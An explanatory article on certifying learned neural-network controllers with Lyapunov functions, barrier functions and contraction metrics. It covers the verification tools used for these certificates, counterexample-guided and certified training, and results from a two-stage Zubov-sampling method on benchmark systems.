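# Barrier functions and contraction metrics compared with Lyapunov functions for certifying learned nonlinear controllers

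## What does a certificate prove about a learned controller?

Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics are certificates. A certificate is a function of a system's state, the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant. If the function satisfies a particular inequality at every state in a region, that proves something about every trajectory there. Lyapunov theory is more than a century old, but engineers have taken a fresh interest in these tools because they now train neural networks as controllers, which read a machine's state and choose its next command. A trained network can fly a quadrotor or keep a robot on its feet, but often the only evidence that it works comes from trials. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the alternative of training a certificate alongside the controller. Researchers have tried this on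 walking robots with uncertain parameters, on quadrotors flying through turbulence from propeller wash, and on groups of more than 1,000 agents.

### Why test runs are not enough

The state of a pendulum with a motor at its pivot is two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity. Testing 1,000 values of each takes a million runs and still leaves infinitely many untested states between any two neighbouring test points. A quadrotor's state has twelve numbers, and testing even ten values of each would take a trillion runs. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, a Caltech thesis, concludes that exhaustive simulation is impossible for this reason.

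Testing can miss a controller's failures when they occur from only a small share of starting states. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) studies PID controllers, the standard industrial type, which react to the error, its running total and its rate of change. In simulation, one of them diverged from 0.52% of randomly drawn starting states, so 100 random tests would miss the problem entirely about 59% of the time. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that testing alone cannot provide the guarantee needed for uses such as autonomous driving and power systems.

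### Replacing trajectories with an inequality

Suppose the system is dx/dt = F(x, u), where x is the state and u is the control input. A controller π sets u = π(x). Substituting this into the system gives the closed-loop system dx/dt = F(x, π(x)), whose motion depends only on the state. A neural network with frozen weights is a complicated function π, so the same substitution works.

Much of the theory assumes a control-affine system, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, which is linear in the control input u. For the pendulum, for example, the angular acceleration is (−mgl sin θ − bω + u)/(ml²), where m is the mass, l the length, b the damping, u the motor torque, θ the angle and ω the angular velocity. The angle appears inside a sine, but the torque is only multiplied by a constant. Many mechanical systems are control-affine because forces and torques enter Newton's laws linearly.

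By the chain rule, any smooth function V of the state changes at the rate dV/dt = ∇V(x) · F(x, π(x)) as the system moves. This rate, the dot product of the gradient of V and the velocity at x, is called the derivative of V along the dynamics. It can be computed from the state and the system's equations, without computing a trajectory.

*Underactuated Robotics*, an MIT course text (Tedrake, 2024), illustrates this with the damped pendulum. There is no practical formula for θ(t), but when the motor is off, the total energy E = ½ml²ω² − mgl cos θ has the derivative −bω². This is never positive, so the energy never rises, whatever the starting state. An inequality that holds at every state therefore proves a claim about all future time. For a controller that acts in discrete steps, the difference V(next state) − V(x) replaces the derivative.

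### Lyapunov's theorem

The sublevel set of V at a number ρ is the set of states where V(x) ≤ ρ. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. The region of attraction of a target state is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target.

Suppose the closed loop has an equilibrium at the target, x = 0, and V is continuously differentiable, with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else. Suppose also that the sublevel set of V at some ρ is bounded, and that dV/dt < 0 at every state in it except 0. Then, by Lyapunov's theorem, the sublevel set is forward invariant and lies entirely in the region of attraction of 0. Such a V is called a Lyapunov function.

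A trajectory can leave the set only if V rises above ρ, which cannot happen because V is decreasing wherever it equals ρ. So the trajectory stays in the set, and V keeps decreasing along it. The states with c ≤ V ≤ ρ, for any c > 0, form a closed, bounded set that does not contain the target, so dV/dt has a negative maximum −m on that set. If V levelled off at c, it would decrease at a rate of at least m forever and eventually fall below zero, but V is never negative. So V tends to 0 and the state tends to the target.

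If the strict inequality is weakened to dV/dt ≤ 0, the sublevel set is still forward invariant, but the state may not converge to the equilibrium. The stronger condition dV/dt ≤ −αV, for some α > 0, also bounds how fast V decays, since it implies V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))e^(−αt).

Showing that V decreases throughout a box does not prove that every trajectory starting there converges, though people new to the theorem often read it that way. For example, the system dx/dt = −x + 4y, dy/dt = −4x − y with V = x² + y² has dV/dt = −2(x² + y²), so V decreases everywhere in the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1 except at the origin. But at the point (1, 0.9), dx/dt is 2.6, so the state leaves the square immediately, even though V is decreasing. The check does not cover states outside the square, where the motor may saturate and the state may diverge.

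The disc V ≤ 1 is the largest sublevel set that fits in the square. Trajectories that start in the disc stay there because V decreases everywhere on the disc's boundary. The certificate therefore covers the disc, which is about 79% of the square, but not the corners. Dawson and colleagues state the theorem with the whole domain as the region of attraction, which is correct only if no trajectory can leave the domain.

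Li and colleagues allow a sublevel set that extends outside the box. They cut it off at the box's edge and require that the velocity not point outward wherever the set meets that edge. The point (1, 0.9) fails this condition.

In discrete time, a state can also jump over the edge of the checked box without touching it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, handle this by drawing a slightly larger box that contains every state reachable in one step from the checked box. They then find c*, the smallest value of V in the ring between the two boxes. A trajectory that starts in the checked box with V below c* can never land in the ring, because V would have to rise to get there, so every sublevel set below c* is a valid certificate.

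The restriction can exclude states where V decreases. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height. The set where V decreases was larger than any sublevel set that fits in the target domain, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the controller's real region of attraction exceeds the certified one. That may well be true, but decrease on the extra states does not prove it, for the same reason that it proves nothing about the corners of the square.

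In the controller study with the 0.52% failure rate, the certificate, a quadratic V, covers 88.4% of the random starts, while 99.48% converge in simulation. About one start in nine therefore converges without a proof. This shortfall is called conservatism, and it means that a state outside the certified set may still converge. For a different controller in the same paper, the quadratic certificate covers 99.99% of starts, so the shortfall depends heavily on the case.

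### A worked example

Take the control-affine system dx/dt = x³ + u, with a single number as its state. Without control, x³ pushes every state except 0 away from 0. Let the controller be u = −x, which a small network could easily learn. The closed loop is then

dx/dt = −x + x³.

Tedrake uses this equation to introduce the region of attraction. Choose V = x². Its derivative along the dynamics is

dV/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

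The time derivative of V is negative when 0 < |x| < 1, zero at 0 and ±1, and positive when |x| > 1. For any ρ between 0 and 1, the sublevel set V ≤ ρ is the interval from −√ρ to √ρ, and V decreases everywhere in it except at 0. Every starting point in (−1, 1) lies in one of these intervals and therefore converges to 0.

The theorem also bounds how fast V decays. When |x| ≤ 0.5, the factor 1 − x² is at least 0.75, so dV/dt ≤ −1.5V and V decays at least as fast as e^(−1.5t).

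In this case the certificate covers every starting state that converges to the origin. The controller and the cubic term cancel exactly at 1 and −1, so those states are rest points, and from any state further out the cubic term is larger and pushes the state away. The equation's exact solution shows how a simulation could mislead. From x = 1.001, the state reaches only about 1.06 after two units of time, then goes to infinity at about 3.1. An engineer who stopped the run at two would have seen little change. Tests can therefore miss failures that occur after a run ends, as well as those from untested starting states. The inequality involves no time horizon and has neither limitation.

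Training a network to find V for this system also requires finding the region of attraction. SciML's *Estimating the Region of Attraction*, a software demonstration, uses the same equation and trains on the interval from −2 to 2. No V can strictly decrease along trajectories on that whole interval, because the velocity is zero at ±1 and so dV/dt is zero there too. Training can therefore succeed on only part of the interval, and a good result is a region close to (−1, 1).

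### Convergence, safety and tracking

A user may want more than convergence to a point. The spiral system in the square converges, but from (0, 1) it turns clockwise and crosses the horizontal axis at about (0.68, 0) on its way in. If there is a wall at that spot, the robot hits it even though the Lyapunov function is valid.

A barrier function h can be used to prove that the state never enters a bad set. The function is at least zero on the states the user accepts and negative on the bad ones, and its condition stops h from falling below zero along any trajectory that starts in the accepted set. The set where h is at least zero is therefore forward invariant. This does not prove that the state reaches a target. For example, an undamped pendulum conserves energy, so one that starts swinging with too little energy to go over the top never does, but it also never settles.

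A Lyapunov function that certifies stability also proves a limited form of safety. Every sublevel set that Lyapunov's theorem certifies is forward invariant, so a trajectory that starts in the set avoids everything outside it. The function does not prove that the trajectory avoids an obstacle inside the set.

A drone tracking a moving path has no fixed target. Dawson and colleagues note that a controller built for a fixed point can follow a slowly moving reference, but in general tracking requires the distance to the reference to shrink exponentially, whatever the reference is. A contraction metric proves this by showing that any two neighbouring trajectories approach each other, with the distance between them measured by a state-dependent matrix M(x). The drone therefore converges to the reference if the reference is itself a possible trajectory of the system under that controller. This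 pairwise convergence is equivalent to convergence to a point for linear systems, but stronger for nonlinear ones.

Aleksandr Lyapunov published *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion* in 1892 and defended it as a doctoral dissertation in Moscow the same year, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Lyapunov, Aleksandr Mikhailovich* (2008). In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), Prajna and Jadbabaie adapted barrier certificates, until then used to check models against data, to prove safety. The usual reference for contraction is a 1998 paper by Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine, though Jouffroy, in *Some ancestors of contraction analysis*, found most of its results in a 1949 paper by D. C. Lewis.

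Each certificate depends on an inequality that holds at every state of a region, but training only penalises violations at sampled states. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that when the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold at the samples but must still be established over the whole domain. A neural certificate that has only passed its samples is therefore unproven at other states, just like a controller that has only passed its tests. Establishing the inequality over the whole region requires a verifier, which is software that proves an inequality at every state or reports failure.

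## How can a condition be checked at every state?

Verifying any of the three certificates means showing that an expression F(x) is at most zero at every state in a continuous region. For a contraction metric, F is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The main tools for checking the condition are grids of samples with a margin, linear bounds on networks, mixed-integer programming, SMT solvers and sum-of-squares programming.

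### Turning a curved set into a box

α,β-CROWN, the neural network verifier that Li and colleagues apply to control problems, accepts only boxes, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Sublevel sets are usually curved. Proving the inequality on a whole box around the set is often too much to ask, because V may increase near the corners even when the certificate is valid. Li and colleagues therefore move the set into the condition. "If V(x) ≤ ρ, then dV/dt < 0" means the same as "either dV/dt < 0 or V(x) > ρ", and the verifier tries to prove the either/or statement at every state of the box.

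The earlier example used the system dx/dt = −x + x³, with V = x², ρ = 0.81 and the box from −2 to 2. At x = 0.5, V decreases at a rate of 0.375. At x = 1.5, V increases, but the statement still holds because V is 2.25, which puts the state outside the set. The verifier therefore has to prove that the larger of −dV/dt and V − ρ is positive.

The requirement that dV/dt be negative wherever V is below ρ fails at the target, x = 0, where dV/dt is zero. Close to the target, −dV/dt is positive but so small that an approximate bound cannot show that it is positive. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues check only the region between a small sublevel set of V and a larger one. This proves that every trajectory that starts in the larger set enters the smaller one and stays there. Convergence to the target itself needs a separate argument, for example about the linearised system.

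For a barrier function, the statement becomes "either the barrier condition holds or h(x) < 0". At each state, a control barrier function needs only one permitted input that satisfies the condition. In a control-affine system the condition is linear in the input, so if the permitted inputs form a box, the best one is always at a corner. The box for a drone with four rotors has 16 corners. For contraction in discrete time, Li and colleagues compare each state x with a neighbour x + δ, so the verifier must cover a box of pairs, which has twice as many dimensions as a box of states.

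### Samples plus a margin

Checking F at a grid of points can prove a condition at every state if there is a limit on how much F changes between the points. A Lipschitz constant L gives such a limit, because the values of F at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. If every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point, and F is at most −Lτ at every grid point, then F is at most zero everywhere.

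*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) checks contraction metrics this way. L needs its own proof because an estimate from samples could be too low. For polynomial metrics and dynamics, Preciado computes L from the coefficients.

The method can reject a valid certificate if the true maximum of F is closer to zero than Lτ. A finer grid reduces τ, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Preciado estimates from measurements on a two-variable system that a proof needs about 250,000 points for two variables, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for six. The estimate assumes that the ratio of slack to L stays the same as variables are added, which Preciado did not test.

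### The dependency problem

The other tools handle whole regions instead of points. The simplest way to bound a function over a box is interval arithmetic, which replaces each variable with its range and applies every operation to the ranges. For example, if F(x) = x² − x on [0, 1], then x² lies in [0, 1] and −x lies in [−1, 0], so their sum lies in [−1, 1], although the true maximum of F is 0.

For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x² − x an upper bound of 1, which would require x to equal 1 in x² and 0 in −x. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent, which researchers call the dependency problem. Writing the same function as (x − ½)² − ¼, where x occurs once, gives the exact range, from −¼ to 0. Such a rewriting is rarely available for a learned controller, because each state variable enters the condition through V, the controller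 and the dynamics.

Splitting the interval helps because two occurrences of x cannot differ much within a narrow piece.

| Equal pieces of [0, 1] | Upper bound on each piece | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0625, 0, 0.0625, 0.25 | 0.25 |

With n equal pieces the overall bound is 1/n, so proving F ≤ 0.1 takes ten pieces. Branch-and-bound halves only the pieces whose bound is still above 0.1, and it needs six because most of the splitting happens near x = 1. It never proves F ≤ 0 here, since the last piece always has a bound slightly above zero. A verifier can therefore fail to prove a true inequality that holds with no margin.

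### Linear bounds on a network

Linear bounds avoid much of the dependency problem because they keep x in the expression. On [0, 1], the curve x² lies below its chord, x, and above its tangent at ½, x − ¼. Subtracting x from all three gives −¼ ≤ x² − x ≤ 0, which is the exact range, without splitting the interval.

Linear bound propagation bounds each nonlinear step in a network between two lines. The most common step is the ReLU, which outputs max(0, y) for an input y. If y lies between −1 and 3, the chord from (−1, 0) to (3, 3) gives the upper bound 0.75(y + 1), and any line αy with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound. The upper bound is loosest at y = 0, where it is 0.75 and the ReLU outputs 0. For any range from l to u that contains zero, the chord is u(y − l)/(u − l). If the range does not contain zero, the ReLU is a straight line and the bounds are exact, so splitting a box of states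 into smaller boxes often removes the error completely.

The tightness of the lower bound depends on the slope α. The function ReLU(x + 1) − x has a minimum of 1 on [−2, 2]. With α = 0, the lower bound is −x, which can be as low as −2. With α = 1, it is (x + 1) − x = 1, which is the true minimum. α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

Certificates also need bounds on products, since dV/dt is the product of the gradient of V and the velocity. If x ≥ a and y ≥ b, then (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0, and expanding this gives the linear lower bound xy ≥ bx + ay − ab. This inequality and three similar ones form the McCormick relaxation. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen et al., 2025) uses the relaxation to bound a network's gradient, which is a product of matrices, one per layer.

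The verifier then works backwards from the output. It replaces each nonlinear step with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the coefficient in front, and substitutes the layer's weights. The result is a linear function of the state alone that lies below the expression the verifier has to prove positive. The minimum of that function over a box is at a corner, so it can be computed in one line of arithmetic. Li and colleagues estimate that a pass takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

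α,β-CROWN usually begins with a quick search for a violation, then tries one pass over the whole box, and only then starts to split. It can halve the longest side of a box, or the side along which the linear bound varies most. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown".

The number of boxes is the main obstacle. Halving the range of each of a quadrotor's twelve state coordinates produces 4,096 boxes, and cutting each range into four produces almost 17 million. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of the field's annual contest (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The contest's safety-certificate tasks have between two and six state variables.

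### Exact and symbolic methods

Mixed-integer programming represents a ReLU exactly. It solves problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode z = max(0, y), for y between l and u, with a variable a that is 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ ua, z ≤ y − l(1 − a).

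These constraints force z = y when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the last two would reduce to the chord from the linear relaxation, so the encoding is exact only because a must be a whole number. That requirement also makes the problem slow to solve. Fifty ReLUs that can switch on or off allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, and although a good solver rules out most of them in bulk, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of such ReLUs. ReLUs whose input range excludes zero need no extra variable, so tight bounds on those ranges save a lot of computation. The method also requires everything else in the problem to be piecewise linear, which the sine in a pendulum's dynamics is not.

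SMT solvers such as dReal accept sines and exponentials directly. The user asks whether the box contains a state that violates the condition, and the solver tries to rule one out by interval arithmetic and splitting the box. No algorithm can answer every such question when sines are involved, so *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012), which gives the theory behind dReal, relaxes the question by a small tolerance δ. An answer of "unsat" proves that no violating state exists. An answer of "δ-sat" means that a violation exists if the terms of the formula may shift by up to δ, so it may be a false alarm.

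For example, x² − x is never positive on [0, 1] but equals zero at the ends. If the query is whether x² − x > 0 somewhere on the interval, the solver may return δ-sat however small δ is. If the query is whether x² − x > 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the solver must return unsat. A Lyapunov condition has the same difficulty at its target, where the derivative is zero. Gao and colleagues also show that the relaxed problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions. Vertovec and colleagues give poor scaling with network size as the main reason to replace SMT solvers with linear bounds.

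Sum-of-squares programming needs no boxes. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative, and a computer can search for such a sum with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. For the cubic system above, −dV/dt = 2x²(1 − x²), and

2x²(1 − x²) = 0.38x² + 2x²(0.81 − x²).

Inside the set x² ≤ 0.81, both terms on the right are at least zero, and the first is positive everywhere except at the target. This one identity therefore proves the condition throughout the set, including the region next to the target that the box methods have to leave out.

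The sum-of-squares search requires polynomials, and a network with ReLU or tanh units is not a polynomial. Some systems can be rewritten in polynomial form. Preciado notes that a pendulum becomes polynomial if s and c replace the sine and cosine of the angle, with the constraint s² + c² = 1. The search also grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a condition of degree eight, the unknown matrix has 15 rows with two state variables and 1,820 with twelve. Failure to find a sum of squares does not show that the condition is false, since some polynomials are never negative but cannot be written as a sum of squares.

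### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every condition it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it can also prove or disprove every condition, given enough time. All five methods are sound in exact arithmetic, but they differ in completeness.

| Method | Accepts | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a Lipschitz margin | Any function with a proven Lipschitz constant | No: it can reject a true condition |
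| Linear bounds with input splitting | Functions built from steps with known linear bounds | Only when the condition holds or fails by some margin |
| Mixed-integer programming | Piecewise linear functions | Yes |
| SMT solving with dReal | Most common nonlinear functions on a bounded region | Up to the tolerance δ |
| Sum-of-squares programming | Polynomials | No |

Rounding errors and software bugs can invalidate a computed proof. Preciado's program rounds every bound in the unfavourable direction, so rounding can cause a rejection but not a false proof. The proof still applies only to the network as a mathematical function, which can differ from the network as a particular machine runs it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of a machine's floating-point operations. These networks misled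 every verifier the researchers tested.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks with deliberately planted violations, then checked whether any verifier declared those networks safe. They found bugs in three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The annual competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Until 2026 its judges accepted counterexamples that broke the specification only within a small tolerance, so in principle a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that under the new rules, such a counterexample can no longer overturn a proof.

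### Training for a proof

Counterexample-guided training uses failed checks to improve the certificate. The program trains the networks on sampled states, penalizing violations of the condition, and then searches for new violations. It adds the violating states to the training set, retrains, and repeats until a verifier succeeds. The search often uses projected gradient descent, which starts from many states, moves each in the direction that worsens the violation, and puts any state that leaves the search box back inside.

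Zero loss at the sampled states does not prove that the condition holds everywhere. Preciado's experiments also show that a verifier can reject a condition that is true at every state. The training loss required a margin of 0.05, but the proof required a larger margin on a grid of 121 × 121 points. A metric could therefore have zero loss at every state and still fail the check, and further training would not correct it. Of 20 runs, 19 ended without a certificate. Raising the training margin to match the proof's did not help on that grid, because the Lipschitz constant grew during training and all 20 runs diverged. With the matched margin and a grid of 2,001 × 2,001 points, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

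The same gap appears with linear bounds. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, argue that training on individual counterexamples does nothing to tighten the bounds, so the verifier has to split the region into many boxes. They train on boxes instead of states. The loss penalises the proven upper bound on the violation across each box, which gradient descent can reduce because every step of bound propagation is differentiable. After each epoch, the program halves the boxes it has not settled. For a quadrotor that steers by sensor readings, the final verification took less than a tenth as long as it did with the previous best method.

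A network can satisfy this loss by making V large everywhere. Almost no state then has V < ρ, so the either/or statement is true but the certified region is tiny. Shi and colleagues therefore add a loss term that rewards a large region. They also run α,β-CROWN on the finished network, because a weight update for one box can invalidate the proof for another and training can end with a few boxes unproven.

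### Three grades of evidence

Papers on learned controllers report three kinds of evidence, and sometimes use "verified" for more than one of them. A formal proof, the strongest kind, covers every state in the stated region if the model is right and the software is sound.

Adversarial search is weaker, though it is much better than random sampling at finding bad states. Any violation it finds disproves the certificate, but it can miss violations, so finding none doesn't prove that the certificate holds. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this with 206 planted violations in 26 classifier networks, each hidden well enough that strong attacks missed it.

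Simulated trajectories give the weakest guarantee, because they cover finitely many starting states for a finite time. If 10,000 random runs all succeed, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.03% of starting states fail within the length of a run. But simulation tests the controller's behaviour directly, whereas a violated inequality shows that the certificate is wrong even though the controller may still work. Simulation can also use a more detailed model than a verifier can handle, so it can expose errors in the model on which the proof depends.

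## How far do learned Lyapunov certificates reach?

Long and Bayoumi modelled a Lyapunov function with a neural network as early as 1993, as Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) note in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*. The current line of work starts with *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), in which Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together for continuous-time systems and used dReal to find states where the certificate failed. Dai, Landry and colleagues moved to discrete time in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) and used mixed-integer programming instead, which suits networks with ReLU-type units. Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) also worked in discrete time, but searched for violations with gradient steps that take little compute.

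Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to controllers that read sensor measurements instead of the full state. They also let the certified region touch the edge of the training box, and used α,β-CROWN for the proof. Shi and colleagues (2024) then trained directly on the proven bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that the annual verification contest has a benchmark of controllers trained this way.

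With these methods, the engineer must choose the box of states to train on. A small box limits the certified region, but a large one may include states that no controller can stabilize. Most of these methods also need a good starting point, such as a carefully tuned linear controller, because training on counterexamples can only repair a controller that nearly works. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both requirements in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. Their first training stage finds a working controller and a rough region of attraction, and the second removes the remaining violations.

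### Zubov's equation

An ordinary Lyapunov function certifies a region somewhere inside the true region of attraction. A theorem by Vladimir Zubov describes a function that gives the region exactly. Suppose W is 0 at the target, lies strictly between 0 and 1 everywhere else in a set A, and tends to 1 at the boundary of A. Suppose also that along the dynamics

dW/dt = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

at every state in A, where Ψ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Then A is the whole region of attraction. W decreases along every trajectory in A, however close to the boundary it starts, and the factor 1 − W brings the rate to zero at the boundary itself.

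The earlier example, dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², satisfies Zubov's equation with Ψ = 2x², because the derivative of V is −2x²(1 − x²). V reaches 1 exactly at x = 1 and x = −1. This is why that certificate could cover every convergent state.

One solution of the equation adds up the state's distance from the target over its whole future:

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where the trajectory starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. If the state settles at the target quickly enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If the state never settles there, the integral is infinite and W equals 1. For the cubic system with a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W = x²/(2 − x²), which again reaches 1 at ±1.

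A network can learn from the correct values the formula gives as well as from the equation. Simulating every trajectory until it converges would be slow, so the program simulates for a short time T and uses the network's own value at the final state for the rest of the integral. Li and colleagues found that this helped even with T as short as 0.01 seconds.

### Two stages of training

The first stage needs training states on both sides of the current boundary. The estimated region can collapse towards the target if all the states are outside it, and nothing in training drives it to grow if they are all inside. Random sampling provides this mix in two dimensions but not in higher ones. The final region for the cartpole, a cart balancing a pole, fills less than 1% of its training box, so nearly every random state falls outside. The program therefore uses gradient steps to move one batch of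 states inside the estimate, until V is below a threshold near 1, and another batch to where V is as close to 1 as possible.

The training box starts small. At intervals, the program simulates trajectories from inside the current estimate and keeps the ones that converge. It stretches the box to include the farthest states they visited, then enlarges it by a fixed factor. In one cartpole run, the box grew from ±0.4 in all four coordinates to ±4.8 for position, ±3.6 for angle and ±13.2 for both velocities.

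In the second stage, a gradient search looks for states where V fails to decrease, and training corrects these failures. An extra penalty keeps V near 1 at the edge of the box so that the corrections do not distort the region from the first stage.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On the cartpole and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, training failed every check when they removed the first stage or replaced guided sampling with random sampling. With the first stage alone, every run passed simulation but none passed an adversarial search.

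### How large the regions are

Li and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. The table gives the average volume of the region and, for their own method only, the spread between runs. The volumes are in each system's own units, so they can be compared only within a row. The comparison column shows the best of the three discrete-time methods by Wu, Yang, Shi and their colleagues.

| System | States | Best earlier method | Two-stage method | Evidence for the two-stage region |
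|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 ± 3.4 | Proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130.3 | 302.5 ± 10.7 | Proof |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 487.5 | 2,946.5 ± 149.1 | Proof |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 306.3 | 1,169.2 ± 124.5 | Proof |
| Path tracking, large steering limit | 2 | 24.1 | 122.0 ± 3.7 | Proof |
| Path tracking, small steering limit | 2 | 14.9 | 73.8 ± 12.5 | Proof |
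| Cartpole | 4 | 0.93 | 306.1 ± 54.2 | Proof |
| Planar take-off aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 ± 2,300 | Adversarial search |
| Planar (2D) quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.64 ± 4.67 million | Adversarial search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | none | 43,100 ± 18,600 | Adversarial search |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.17 ± 0.64 billion | Simulation |

The two-stage method also succeeded with every seed, while the method by Shi and colleagues produced a cartpole certificate in only one of five runs. The gain is 2.3 times for the double integrator, 2.9 for the Van der Pol oscillator and 3.8 for the pendulum with small torque, all below the range of 5 to 150,000 times given in the paper's summary.

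Most of the largest gain comes from the growing box. The earlier methods trained the planar quadrotor in a fixed box with a volume of about 2,700, based on the limits that Li and colleagues give. However good the training was, no region inside that box could have a volume near 6.64 million. The larger region is still useful if an engineer cares about states outside the fixed box.

A region's volume can also include the same physical state more than once. In the example run for the pendulum with large torque, the final box allows angles up to 30 radians, almost five full turns, and angular velocities up to 120 radians per second. One full turn at every permitted velocity has a volume of about 1,500. The average region is nearly twice that, so it must include some states more than once, at angles that differ by whole turns.

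### Proof, search and simulation

α,β-CROWN proved the Lyapunov condition for all the two-state systems and for the cartpole. Li and colleagues extended it with tight linear bounds for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid units, which appear in the gradient of V. They also avoided the usual practice of rerunning the whole proof for each candidate size of region. When the verifier meets a violation near the edge of the region, it shrinks the region just enough to exclude that state. The boxes it has already proved remain valid, because the smaller region asks less of them.

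α,β-CROWN took 3.94 seconds on the Van der Pol proof, while dReal took 39,265 seconds, or almost 11 hours. The speedup was smallest on path tracking with the large steering limit, where α,β-CROWN took 3.77 seconds and dReal took 114. On the cartpole, dReal returned no answer and α,β-CROWN took 76,443 seconds, about 21 hours, so going from two states to four multiplied its time by about 20,000. Discrete-time certificates are easier to verify because they compare V at two states, while the continuous-time condition multiplies the gradient of V by the velocity, and linear bounds on products are loose.

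None of the three six-state regions has a full proof; the systems passed only a strong adversarial search. For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN also proved that V decreases in a thin shell where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. This took 209,504 seconds, more than two days. No trajectory can therefore cross the shell outwards, so the set V ≤ 0.2 is forward invariant. The proof does not cover the inside of this set, so it does not rule out a trajectory that circles there forever without reaching the target. The region in the table is also larger than this set, since in an example run it extended to V ≤ 0.89.

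The 3D quadrotor has twelve states. A longer search still found violations of the Lyapunov conditions after the second stage of training, so the quadrotor's V is not a Lyapunov function on the stated region. More than a million simulated trajectories from that region all converged, which suggests that the controller works and that only a tiny share of starting states could fail within the length of a run. No earlier method in the comparison produced any region for this system.

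These proofs leave out a small set around the target, which takes up less than 0.1% of the region in the two-state and cartpole examples. Other researchers prove convergence inside such a set with a separate calculation. For the three-state iron-ball controller in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, dReal checked the condition away from the target. Convergence near the target follows from the linearised closed loop, whose eigenvalues all have real parts of −7.48 or less. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos add a quadratic term to the neural V and choose it so that V provably decreases in a ball around the target. They used dReal for the remaining states and obtained full convergence proofs for two uncontrolled systems with two states each.

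### A target that is not an equilibrium

Lyapunov's theorem requires the target to be an equilibrium, so the controller must output exactly the input that holds the system there. Li and colleagues report that two earlier continuous-time methods did not ensure this, so they compared their results only with discrete-time methods.

The published code for the 2019 method by Chang, Roohi and Gao forces the controller's output to zero at the target. That is right for an upright pendulum, but a vehicle on a curved path has to keep steering even when it is on the path. Li and colleagues tested the released networks from a 2024 method by Wang and Fazlyab and found that none kept the system at the target. For the double integrator, a point mass pushed by a force, the controller's output at the target was 0.3733 instead of 0, so the mass accelerates away from the point where it is supposed to rest.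 It may settle somewhere nearby, but the certificate does not prove convergence to the target.

The two-stage method builds the requirement into the controller:

u(x) = c · tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c)),

where N is the network, x* the target, u* the input that holds the system there and c the input limit. At x* the two network terms cancel and the output is u*, whatever the weights are.

The choice of baselines makes the volumes harder to interpret. A discrete-time certificate describes a system that moves in steps, so the two kinds of region come from different mathematical models of the same machine. Shi and colleagues also end their procedure with a formal check, so for the six-state systems the table compares regions supported only by a search with regions from a method designed for proof.

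### Exact checks for ReLU networks

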